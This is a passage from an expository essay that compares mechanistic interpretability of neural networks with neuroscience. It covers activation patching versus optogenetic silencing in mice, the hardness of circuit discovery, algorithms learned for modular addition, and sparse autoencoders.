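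Testing every layer and token of an eight-token prompt takes 384 patched runs. Doing this for 1,000 such prompts, with ten samples of noise each, takes 3.84 million. Each run takes a fraction of a second on one graphics processor, and researchers can do many at once. However, different ways of corrupting the prompt can give different results. Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times higher than swapping landmarks did.

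Researchers still use the same three runs on newer kinds of model. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that produce text by filling in masked tokens.

### Silencing part of a trained mouse's brain

Ghaderi and colleagues similarly asked which parts of a mouse's cortex are involved in remembering a tone for one second. A thirsty mouse heard one of two brief tones, and one second later a device flicked one of its whiskers. Only after one of the tones, the Go tone, could the mouse get water by licking a spout when it felt the flick, so it had to remember which tone it had heard.

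The mice first had surgery to attach a metal post that held their heads still. Training had four stages, and the hardest took two to four weeks. The mice carried a gene that makes inhibitory neurons fire in blue light, so shining light on an area silenced most of the other neurons there. In each session, the researchers silenced one area on about a third of the trials, during the tone, the delay or the flick.

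Silencing the auditory cortex during the tone reduced correct licking by 39%. During the delay, silencing the auditory cortex had no significant effect, but silencing a frontal area called wM2 reduced licking by 45%. The natural interpretation is that the auditory cortex processes the tone and frontal areas then hold the information until the whisker moves.

The light is much less precise than a patch. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways of silencing cortex and found a typical resolution of about one millimetre. The silencing spread further than the light because neurons that lost input from their silent neighbours became quieter too. A mouse's brain is about ten millimetres long, and a cubic millimetre of its cortex can contain more than 100,000 neurons. With the kind of method Ghaderi and colleagues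 used, silencing took about 18 milliseconds to reach its full effect. When the light went off, the neurons fired more than usual, sometimes for hundreds of milliseconds.

| | Patching GPT-2 XL | Silencing mouse cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Download the model | Surgery and training, including a stage of 2–4 weeks |
| What changes | One activation, replaced by its value from another run | Activity up to about 1 mm from the light |
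| Timing | One exact step of the computation | Windows of 250–450 milliseconds, plus a 100-millisecond fade |
| Places tested | Every layer and token | Six areas, one per session |
| Repetitions | 1,000 prompts, each with ten samples of noise | 9–20 sessions per area, in 8–10 mice |

Patching replaces the network's original activation with the one it would have had with a different landmark, whereas silencing only suppresses the mouse's neural activity. A mouse that doesn't lick after silencing may have forgotten the tone or may just be impaired in some other way. Nobody can patch a mouse yet, which would mean recording all the neurons in wM2 after a Go tone, recreating the same activity after the other tone, and seeing whether the mouse licked.

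Coarse methods can still answer questions that don't require fine detail. Ghaderi and colleagues found clear differences between areas only a millimetre apart. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021), mice turned a wheel to show which of two patterns had higher contrast. The researchers silenced 52 sites in five mice over 91 sessions, each site on about 1.4% of trials. Activity before a movement was widespread across the cortex, but silencing biased the mice's choices only when it targeted visual areas or one frontal area. The researchers could therefore separate activity that affected the choice from activity that only accompanied it, although the light they used for silencing spread too far to distinguish one visual area from another.

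### Studying the same network again

Two neuroscientists in different laboratories can study the same species but not the same brain. Even in one animal, probes cannot stay in indefinitely, neurons change, and the animal eventually dies. The worm *C. elegans* is only a partial exception, because researchers can identify the same neurons in different worms.

Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can study the same units as everyone else. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 in the vision network InceptionV1 as a car detector. Olah describes thousands of such units as "footholds" that let one group build on another's work. Researchers can also rerun the network from the same state as often as they like, with at most tiny rounding differences between machines, whereas even two consecutive trials in a mouse start from slightly different states.

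Researchers can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the network taken during training, to see when an ability appears. The non-profit research group EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with 154 checkpoints each. Neuroscientists can record an animal's brain activity as it learns, but they cannot return to an earlier state of its brain to run a test they hadn't thought of at the time.

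Researchers can retrain a network from a different random start to check whether a finding depends on that start. If unit 447 detected cars in the first network, a different unit may do so in the second, or the second may spread the same information over many units. Even a perfect explanation of one network might therefore need a lot of new work before it applies to the next. Brains are easier to study in this respect, because structures such as the substantia nigra are in about the same place and do about the same job in every person, and even in other species.

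### Knowing how the network learned

Nobody knows exactly what learning rule the cortex uses, or whether a brain has anything like a single objective. Developers of an artificial network choose the learning rule and the loss function, and can record all the training data. Ghaderi and colleagues randomly chose which tone would mean Go for each mouse, but they had no control over the mouse's earlier life or its evolution.

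Because researchers control how an artificial network is trained, they can run some experiments that have no real counterpart in animals. They can remove every document about a topic from the training data, train another copy, and compare the two. They can also keep the data the same and change only the objective. But researchers cannot tell from the learning rule what procedure the network learned.

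Millidge hopes that many such findings will add up to a theory of how networks learn their internal representations, much as statistical mechanics explains the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Park doubted this would work, because statistical mechanics relies on parts mixing evenly, whereas particular local interactions probably matter a great deal in a network. No such theory exists yet for large models, so knowing how a network was made is currently more useful for designing experiments than for explaining their results.

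### Speed and ethics

Millidge estimates that these differences make experimental results "orders of magnitude faster and easier to get". A neuroscientist may train animals for months and then get noisy data from a few of them. An interpretability researcher can load a model, change something, look at the result and try again the same afternoon.

Fast experiments also shorten the time spent making sense of the data. In the earlier example of a 100-year problem, that work still took 20 years when measurements were instant. But part of those 20 years would go on following up wrong ideas, and researchers who can test an idea in an hour will abandon wrong ones sooner. Fast experiments don't supply the right idea, however, and they don't help researchers who keep asking the wrong question.

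Experiments on artificial networks are also easier to justify ethically. Ghaderi and colleagues needed approval from the Swiss veterinary authorities, opened the skulls of the mice they recorded from, and limited the animals to a millilitre of water a day during training. Olah cares a lot about animal welfare and is glad not to have to weigh suffering against the value of each experiment. He also thought it worth asking whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration, and he named that possibility among his worries in the 2026 keynote. If they did, researchers would also need to justify copying, damaging and rerunning them.

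### Where the 2021 list needs revising

Olah wrote his list mainly about vision networks, and one of the six advantages is largely specific to them. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position in an image. The first layer of InceptionV1 applies 64 detectors at 112 × 112 positions each, so researchers need to understand only 64 different units out of 802,816. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct units in InceptionV1's early vision layers, even with a very broad definition of early vision, and researchers can study that many one by one.

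A language model also shares weights, since it applies the same units to every token, so a longer text doesn't add units to understand. But GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 distinct MLP units. If a researcher needed an hour for each unit, 1,000 units would take about six months of full-time work, and 307,200 would take about 150 years. Many of the units are also polysemantic, so an hour might not be enough.

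Another advantage was feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen unit's response. If a unit responds to photographs of dogs, researchers may not be able to tell whether it detects the whole head, an ear or the fur. Olah argued that the optimised image can settle this, since anything in it is there because it made the unit respond more, but he acknowledged a caveat about the constraints researchers add to make the images recognisable.

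Tests with people have been less encouraging. In one, participants looked at images that strongly activate a unit and guessed which of two new images would also activate it strongly. According to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), they were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimised images and 92% when they were ordinary photographs.

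In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested Olah's causal claim more directly. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy the unit would respond to more strongly. Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they could guess that the main object mattered. Those who saw optimised images were right 68% of the time, but those who saw ordinary photographs or other alternatives did about as well, at 66% to 67%.

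Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how an optimised image can mislead. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs, but when researchers optimise an image to activate it, they get a doughnut. A small added classifier switches the unit's behaviour depending on whether the input is a photograph. The network's accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary networks presumably don't contain such a trick, but Geirhos and colleagues found that they too process optimised images largely along different paths from photographs. So Olah was right that the pattern in the optimised image makes the unit respond, but something else may make it respond to photographs.

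Newer methods of visualisation may help people more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the choice of method affected how well 174 participants predicted a network's responses, although the units came from the output layer, where researchers already know what each one stands for. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method that did better than its rivals in a study with 58 people. But a high score may not show much understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a common version of the test, which also shows images that barely activate the unit. If those images show corn, a participant can rule out the picture of corn and choose the other one without knowing what the unit detects.

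Feature visualisation is also hard to apply to language models, because text consists of separate tokens and researchers cannot change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel.

The biggest change since 2021 is that outside researchers have less access to the leading models. InceptionV1 was public, so Olah could assume that everyone was studying the same network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models. Outside researchers can usually send these models text and read the replies, but cannot record or patch their activations. Other developers release weights but not the training data, so outsiders lose most of the advantage of knowing a network's origins. Training a leading model probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even its developer is unlikely to train ten more from different random starts to see which findings recur.

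For most scientists, then, the full list applies only to smaller or older models. Companies could remove much of this limit on access by sharing more, whereas no policy would let neuroscientists read every synapse in a living brain.

### The gaps that neuroscientists are narrowing

In some respects, neuroscience is now the more open field. The Cosyne account describes public archives such as DANDI and the shared databases of the International Brain Laboratory, to which laboratories around the world contribute recordings and videos of mice. Anyone can download and reanalyse these data, but most researchers cannot do the same with the activations of a leading language model.

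Recording has improved greatly in the past decade, both in how much of the brain researchers can cover and in how finely. Li and colleagues reduced the spread of silencing to about half a millimetre by using a virus to confine the light-sensitive protein to a small patch of cortex. In a separate experiment, Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced areas with pulses of only 25 milliseconds to find out when each one mattered. Yet Ba thinks mechanistic theories have, if anything, become more elusive as researchers have moved away from highly structured experiments. If he is right, better access to the brain has not been enough on its own to produce such theories.

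Neuroscientists are also building artificial networks that stand in for brains. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes "foundation models" trained on vast amounts of neural data and judged by how well they predict. Researchers can record, silence and rerun such a model as freely as any other artificial network, and can use it to design images that should excite a real neuron. Olah pointed out in 2021 that part of such an image may excite the artificial neuron without being needed to excite the real one. Researchers therefore have to check the results in the animal, and they still can't copy a trained mouse or return it to the moment before it heard the tone.

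## What stays hard when everything can be measured

Researchers with full access to a network still have to infer how it works from what they measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who knows every force and can measure and move any atom, but would still have to explain the weather. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare how people draw conclusions about brains and about artificial networks, and find the same gaps between evidence and explanation in both fields.

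### Information that nothing uses

A decoder can recover information that the rest of the system doesn't use. Researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to work out what kind of object a person is looking at. But in a 2018 study by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the objects. Neural networks likewise encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much a network relies on them.

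Better recordings can make this problem worse, because a decoder with access to more units can recover more variables, including ones the system doesn't use.

Searching for individual neurons that respond to a variable can lead to the opposite mistake. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded every neuron that was selective for certain features of a task and could still decode those features from the remaining neurons as a group. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time might have concluded that the excluded ones carried all the information.

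### Effects without roles

If changing a component changes behaviour, the component matters in some way, but researchers still don't know what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain area disrupts singing at once. Permanently damaging the same area also disrupts singing, but the birds recover. Hu and colleagues propose that sudden silencing upsets circuits downstream. A researcher who had only tried silencing would have overestimated how much of the song depends on that area.

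In language models, ablation can instead make a component look less important than it is. When researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies across inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and later heads add an extra 2 points when it is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 1 point.

Removing the earlier head changes the input to the later heads, so they compute a different output in the same run. The model hasn't relearned anything, though a bird might. Researchers can correct for the changed output by holding the later heads at their usual values while they remove the earlier one, but nobody can do this in a finch.

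But we can measure the head's contribution exactly and still not know what the head does. A head that raises the score of "Paris" might retrieve the capital of France, copy a word from earlier in the text, or pass on something that another head retrieved. Hu and colleagues recommend working out what each explanation predicts, then choosing an experiment for which the predictions differ.

One example is an experiment on mice that Nuo Li and colleagues published in 2016. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already planned, activity in a frontal area on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. Each side might hold the plan independently, both might hold copies, or each might need the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered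 by the end of the wait. So either side can hold the plan, and the intact side can restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the restored plan came from.

### Blaming the wrong part

An intervention can also make a component appear to carry information that it doesn't. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 units with a large effect and set them to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect.

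The model needed a roughly constant signal from the 12 units, but they could not have determined which city it chose. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, and when Yavuz replaced them with activations from questions about other countries, the model's preference hardly changed. The standard control, a comparison with random units, did not reveal this, so it would have been natural to conclude that the 12 units help the model recall capitals.

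Patching can mislead as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a dispute over whether patching along a direction in a network can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. An invented network with three units shows how this might happen. Units 1 and 2 both copy the input x, unit 3 is always 0, and

output = u₁ + 2u₃

Unit 2 has no effect on the output, and unit 3 carries no information. Suppose x is 1, so the output is 1. A researcher patches in the value of u₂ + u₃ from a run where x was 3, raising both units by the same amount. The sum has to rise from 1 to 3, so u₂ becomes 2 and u₃ becomes 1. The output is now 1 + 2, or 3, the same as if the input had been changed to 3.

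The network normally uses only unit 1, even though this result is perfect by the usual standard and suggests that the network stores x in units 2 and 3. The patch copied x from a unit that doesn't affect the output into one that does but normally carries no information about x.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. This holds for the invented network if the researcher only wants to change its output, but if she wants to remove x, erasing units 2 and 3 will do nothing.

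The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* adds that researchers can sometimes change a specific behaviour by editing weights outside the part of the network they had identified as responsible for it. The essay treats this as a warning for neuroscientists too, because they routinely silence or stimulate neurons to infer which ones are responsible for a function. The finches show how that inference can fail.

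### Explanations that fail on new data

A description can fit everything researchers have observed and still be wrong about the cause. The Transmitter's example is L-DOPA, which relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but can also cause headaches. A program trained on patients' records might learn to treat headaches as a sign that the Parkinson's symptoms have eased. If the patients took painkillers for the headaches, the program would wrongly predict that those symptoms had returned. Predictions based on dopamine would still be correct, because the relief depends on dopamine.

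The essay treats a causal explanation as a prediction that stays correct when someone intervenes. To find one, researchers have to choose the right interventions, and even a complete recording doesn't show which ones those are.

Simplified accounts of artificial networks can fail in the same way. Researchers often reduce the activity of many units to a few main directions, in both brains and artificial networks. According to The Transmitter, such a summary can reproduce a model's behaviour on its training data but fail on data of another kind. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that the circuit researchers find can also change substantially when they replace the examples used to find it with others that represent the same concept. If a circuit for recognising dogs changes with the choice of dog photographs, it may partly reflect those particular photographs rather than how the network recognises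 dogs in general.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Sometimes several explanations pass every test researchers have set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher removes B, the network still gives the right output, so A alone looks like a complete circuit. The same is true of B alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help to decide between them, because each has one unit.

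Here a better experiment gives a unique answer. With an input of 0, the researcher sets B to 1. The network's output becomes 1, but the circuit with only A still predicts 0. Setting A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both units passes all the tests.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation of a trained network. They define an explanation as a circuit plus a mapping. The circuit is a set of units and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. The mapping translates activations into the variables of an algorithm. For example, a high value of some unit might mean "at least one input is 1". They call a circuit perfect if it answers every test input correctly with the rest of the network removed, and a mapping perfect if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same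 effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 perfect ones, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for them in the network. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. They found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total.

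When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, with no clear further drop after four functions. These networks had far more capacity than they needed, and many of the circuits presumably differ only by a spare unit or two. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

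Some evidence comes from pretrained models. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate step. For most questions, the model then gave the intermediate answer a higher probability than the final one. Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In the *Lion King* example, four units were enough to cause this change in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

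All 12 units together changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it alone. The results come from one researcher and small models, and patching in activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably. But the results show that "these 12 units cause the answer" can be true even when most of the 12 are unnecessary.

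*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that different circuits for a task carried out the same computation, which would make this kind of multiplicity fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found otherwise for the circuits it tested. When it varied seven choices that researchers can reasonably make differently, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

How much it matters that two different accounts fit the same measurements depends on what the accounts are for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. Two accounts of a network that have only agreed on the inputs tested so far are not interchangeable in this way, because they may disagree about an untested input.

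Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its output, and they argue that each network has one ideal explanation of this kind. Their requirement would rule out many explanations that only get the output right. But Méloux and colleagues already required their mappings to match what happens inside the network when researchers change it, and 159 mappings passed.

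### The cost of trying everything

One way to avoid all these mistakes would be to test every combination of components. For Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, with 3,510 transistors, the number of possible lesions is

| Lesions | Number | Time at one per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single transistors | 3,510 | 59 minutes |
| Pairs | 3,510 × 3,509 / 2 = 6,158,295 | 71 days |
| Triples | About 7.2 billion | About 228 years |
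| All subsets | 2³⁵¹⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵⁶ | Impossible |

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Faster computers would make triples feasible, but every additional transistor doubles the number of subsets.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves limits on how much any general method can improve on trying every subset. It considers the multilayer perceptron, a network of successive layers of simple units that is also a component of transformers, and assumes that researchers know every weight. In one version of the problem, researchers have an input x and a number u, and want a circuit of at most u units that, with everything else removed, gives the same output on x as the whole network.

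This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method always finds one in time that grows as a polynomial of the network's size (such as its square or cube). Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit can require considering every input. This helps explain why circuits that pass tests on one set of data often fail on another.

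Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for many other questions, including these:

| What researchers want to find | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small circuit that gives the right output on its own | NP-complete | Complete for a class thought to be harder |
| A small set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
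| A small set of units that, when patched, produces another input's output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another | Easy | Unknown |
| A working circuit, with one unit known to be indispensable to it | Easy | Unknown |

The hard problems stay hard even if the network has only a few layers. They also stay hard if we accept a circuit close to the smallest possible size, under every definition of "close" that Adolfi and colleagues tried.

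The easy problems are informative too. It is easy to find units that respond to faces and not to houses, and both fields began largely with such findings. It is also easy to find a circuit with one indispensable unit. If a researcher removes a network's 3,510 units one at a time in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and wrong by the end (assuming that an empty network gives a different output), so removing at least one of the units must change it from right to wrong. The researcher can find such a unit in 12 runs by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit that remains just before that unit is removed works and needs the unit, but it may also contain thousands of units that it doesn't need.

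Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what some popular methods achieve. ACDC, for example, tests connections one at a time and removes each one that has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) concludes that finding circuits can be infeasible even when researchers can observe and alter everything in an artificial network. Many scientists expect such access to be a shortcut to understanding the network. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) similarly argue that explaining minds through neural circuits would remain computationally difficult even if the practical obstacles disappeared.

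These results are about the worst case. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, but many of the instances that people actually meet may be easy. The results would come close to proving premise 2 if they applied to every brain and every trained network, but worst-case results don't establish that.

### Why trained networks may be easier

The best-known NP-complete problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. Engineers can solve huge formulas when they check chip designs because those formulas have regularities that programs can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate some circuit problems into such formulas and use the same programs.

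Trained networks also have regularities, because training rewards finding patterns that apply to many examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link such patterns to understanding, since they let people describe data more briefly. A worst-case network could be as hard to read as an encrypted message, but ordinary training does not particularly favour networks whose workings are hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises well. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and believe that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

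Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give inconsistent or incomplete circuits. Some methods recovered planted circuits fairly well, but most of those circuits came from short programs written by people, so they probably had more of this structure than most circuits do.

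Researchers also rarely need the smallest possible circuit. A person can understand a radio without knowing the smallest set of parts that would still play music. The hardness results matter more to someone who wants a guarantee, for instance that no combination of failures among certain units could change an output. For a small group of units, researchers can get such a guarantee by checking every subset, as Yavuz did with 12 units. To get one for all the units of a large network, they would need to find a structure that shortens the check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents circuit discovery methods with provable guarantees.

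### Adding numbers on a circle

The best way to test whether complete access is enough is to study networks so small that they should pose no other obstacle. Researchers have studied one task, modular addition, especially closely. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching some limit n, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. With n = 59, there are only 3,481 possible questions, so anyone can check every answer, and the remaining question is how the network gets them right.

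To add two numbers modulo 59, a person would probably add them and subtract 59 if necessary. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer used a quite different method for modular addition. Sharkey and colleagues use it as an example of a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and the revisions that followed.

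The network represents each number as an angle. For some whole number f, called a frequency, it places a at the angle 2πfa/n on a circle, and b at 2πfb/n. It then adds the angles. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the wrapping around happens by itself. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by how well its angle matches:

score(c) = Σ_f cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The sum is over the frequencies the network has learned. Each cosine is 1 for the right answer and usually lower for the others.

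One frequency would be enough in principle, but the network would barely distinguish neighbouring answers. With n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the ones next to it score 0.994. If the network also uses f = 10, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.80. The gap grows from about 0.006 to 0.20 because wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually score lower at the other. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and eight frequencies. Ablation experiments supported their account, which became known as the "clock".

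Then Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that slightly different training settings could produce another algorithm, the "pizza". Instead of adding the angles of a and b, this network averages their positions on the circle. For f = 1, the average is the point

cos(π(a − b)/n) × [cos(π(a + b)/n), sin(π(a + b)/n)]

The part in square brackets depends on a + b, as it should, but the factor in front depends on the difference between a and b, which is irrelevant to the answer. When n is 59, 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so this factor is only about 0.03. Their average is therefore close to the centre and carries a very weak signal, and the network has to use other frequencies for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues even found clocks and pizzas in the same network.

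The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its design. Theorists showed that a network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs can learn every available frequency (29 when n is 59).

### From addition to permutations

Modular addition forms a mathematical group, roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of rearranging a list form another group. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn all groups in the same way. Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. On this account, networks learn some of these matrices and multiply them, and adding angles is a special case of this method.

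Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions but concluded instead that the networks relied on cosets. A coset is a set of operations that share a certain property, such as all the ways of shuffling a pack that leave the ace on top. A network that has computed several cosets that contain the combined shuffle can identify it by elimination. McCracken and colleagues regard this as refuting the claim that networks use one method for all groups.

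McCracken and colleagues then proposed an account, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, that would cover all the earlier findings on modular addition. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and only 10 belongs to both cosets. The method is exact here because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so they define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together when arranged around the circle at a given frequency. Each unit in the first layer responds to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and the network combines many units to find the answer their cosets share.

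On this view, clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, for many values of n. They also proved how many frequencies such a network needs. If the frequencies are random, then the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever the number of frequencies m satisfies

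m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew logarithmically with n.

The proof assumes that each unit's weights follow a cosine wave of a single frequency. Real units only approximate this, and McCracken and colleagues measured how closely. Their proof therefore applies to an idealised network, and they have good evidence that real networks resemble it. Their account is also more general than the earlier ones, partly because it leaves out more detail, such as whether a network adds two angles or averages two points. These are different computations, and someone who wanted to edit the network would need to know which one it used.

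A stricter standard is to use an explanation to prove how accurate a particular trained network is, with less work than checking every input. This exposes gaps that ablation experiments can miss. Wilson Wu and colleagues tried it in 2024 on networks trained to combine rearrangements of five items. Using their own explanation, which combined the accounts of Chughtai and Stander, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for only a little under half of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

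No single test has settled how networks trained on modular addition work. Researchers broadly agree that these networks use circles and a handful of frequencies, but they have disagreed about how a network combines them and how much detail an explanation should include.

### What tiny networks imply about premise 2

Small teams got much further with these networks in two years than neuroscientists did in the decades after mapping the nervous system of *C. elegans*, even though some of the networks have more units than the worm has neurons. We would expect this if limited access to the brain were what held neuroscience back. The teams could test a rival's claim on networks trained in the same way, which is probably why they corrected mistakes so quickly.

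But the comparison also strongly favors the networks because their task was already well understood. Modular addition takes one line to define, and mathematicians had already worked out the theory of groups, whereas nobody can say in one line what a worm's nervous system does. The networks are more like the fly's heading circuit, which also tracks a position on a circle. Neuroscientists have explained that circuit well despite having much poorer access to its workings.

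So success on modular addition is only weak evidence against premise 2. In the earlier illustration, success with full access had a probability of 0.8 if brains and similar systems are merely access-limited, and 0.2 if they are intrinsically hard. But modular addition is so simple that researchers would probably have solved it either way, so the two probabilities should be closer together. With 0.95 and 0.8, for example, success would lower the probability of intrinsic hardness only from 0.51 to 0.47.

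The corrections are evidence about methods because capable researchers, with complete access to a tiny network and results from ablation experiments, still proposed a universal account that others soon rejected. The same mistake would be harder to catch in a system where nobody knows the right answers in advance or has the relevant mathematics ready.

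## How far interpretability of large models has got

Large language models are a better test of premise 2 than modular addition, because nobody knows in advance how they work. If neuroscience has been slow only because brains are hard to measure, research on these models should move quickly.

Interpretability research is recent, and until about 2020 Chris Olah and others worked mainly on vision networks, where they found units that detect wheels or cars. Olah, Dario Amodei and others then founded the AI company Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, and turned to language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recalls that a few units made sense but most were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units.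 Superposition held up the work until researchers found that sparse autoencoders could partly separate the features.

### Separating the features

A layer with two units could represent three features. When feature A is present, it adds (1, 0) to the units' activations. B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Unit 1 has the value −0.5 whether B or C is present, so nobody could interpret it by itself.

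A sparse autoencoder reads the activations x and calculates a strength for each component in its dictionary, setting negative values to zero. It then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the tables W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many components at once. In the example, a good dictionary has one component for each of the three directions. If only B is present, the match between the activations and the three directions is −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only B, which is correct. But this works only if few features are present together. If A, B and C are all present, they cancel out, so both units are at zero and the autoencoder detects none of them.

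In a real model, researchers don't know the features in advance. They choose the size of the dictionary, train it on activations from a large amount of text, and infer what each component represents from the passages that activate it most. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion features. Researchers can also amplify a feature. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

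### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it reads. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output, so its features can take over the MLP's job. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

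ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_{k→l} a_k

Here ŷ_l is the predicted output of the MLP in layer l, a_k holds the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W_{k→l} determines how much those features contribute to layer l.

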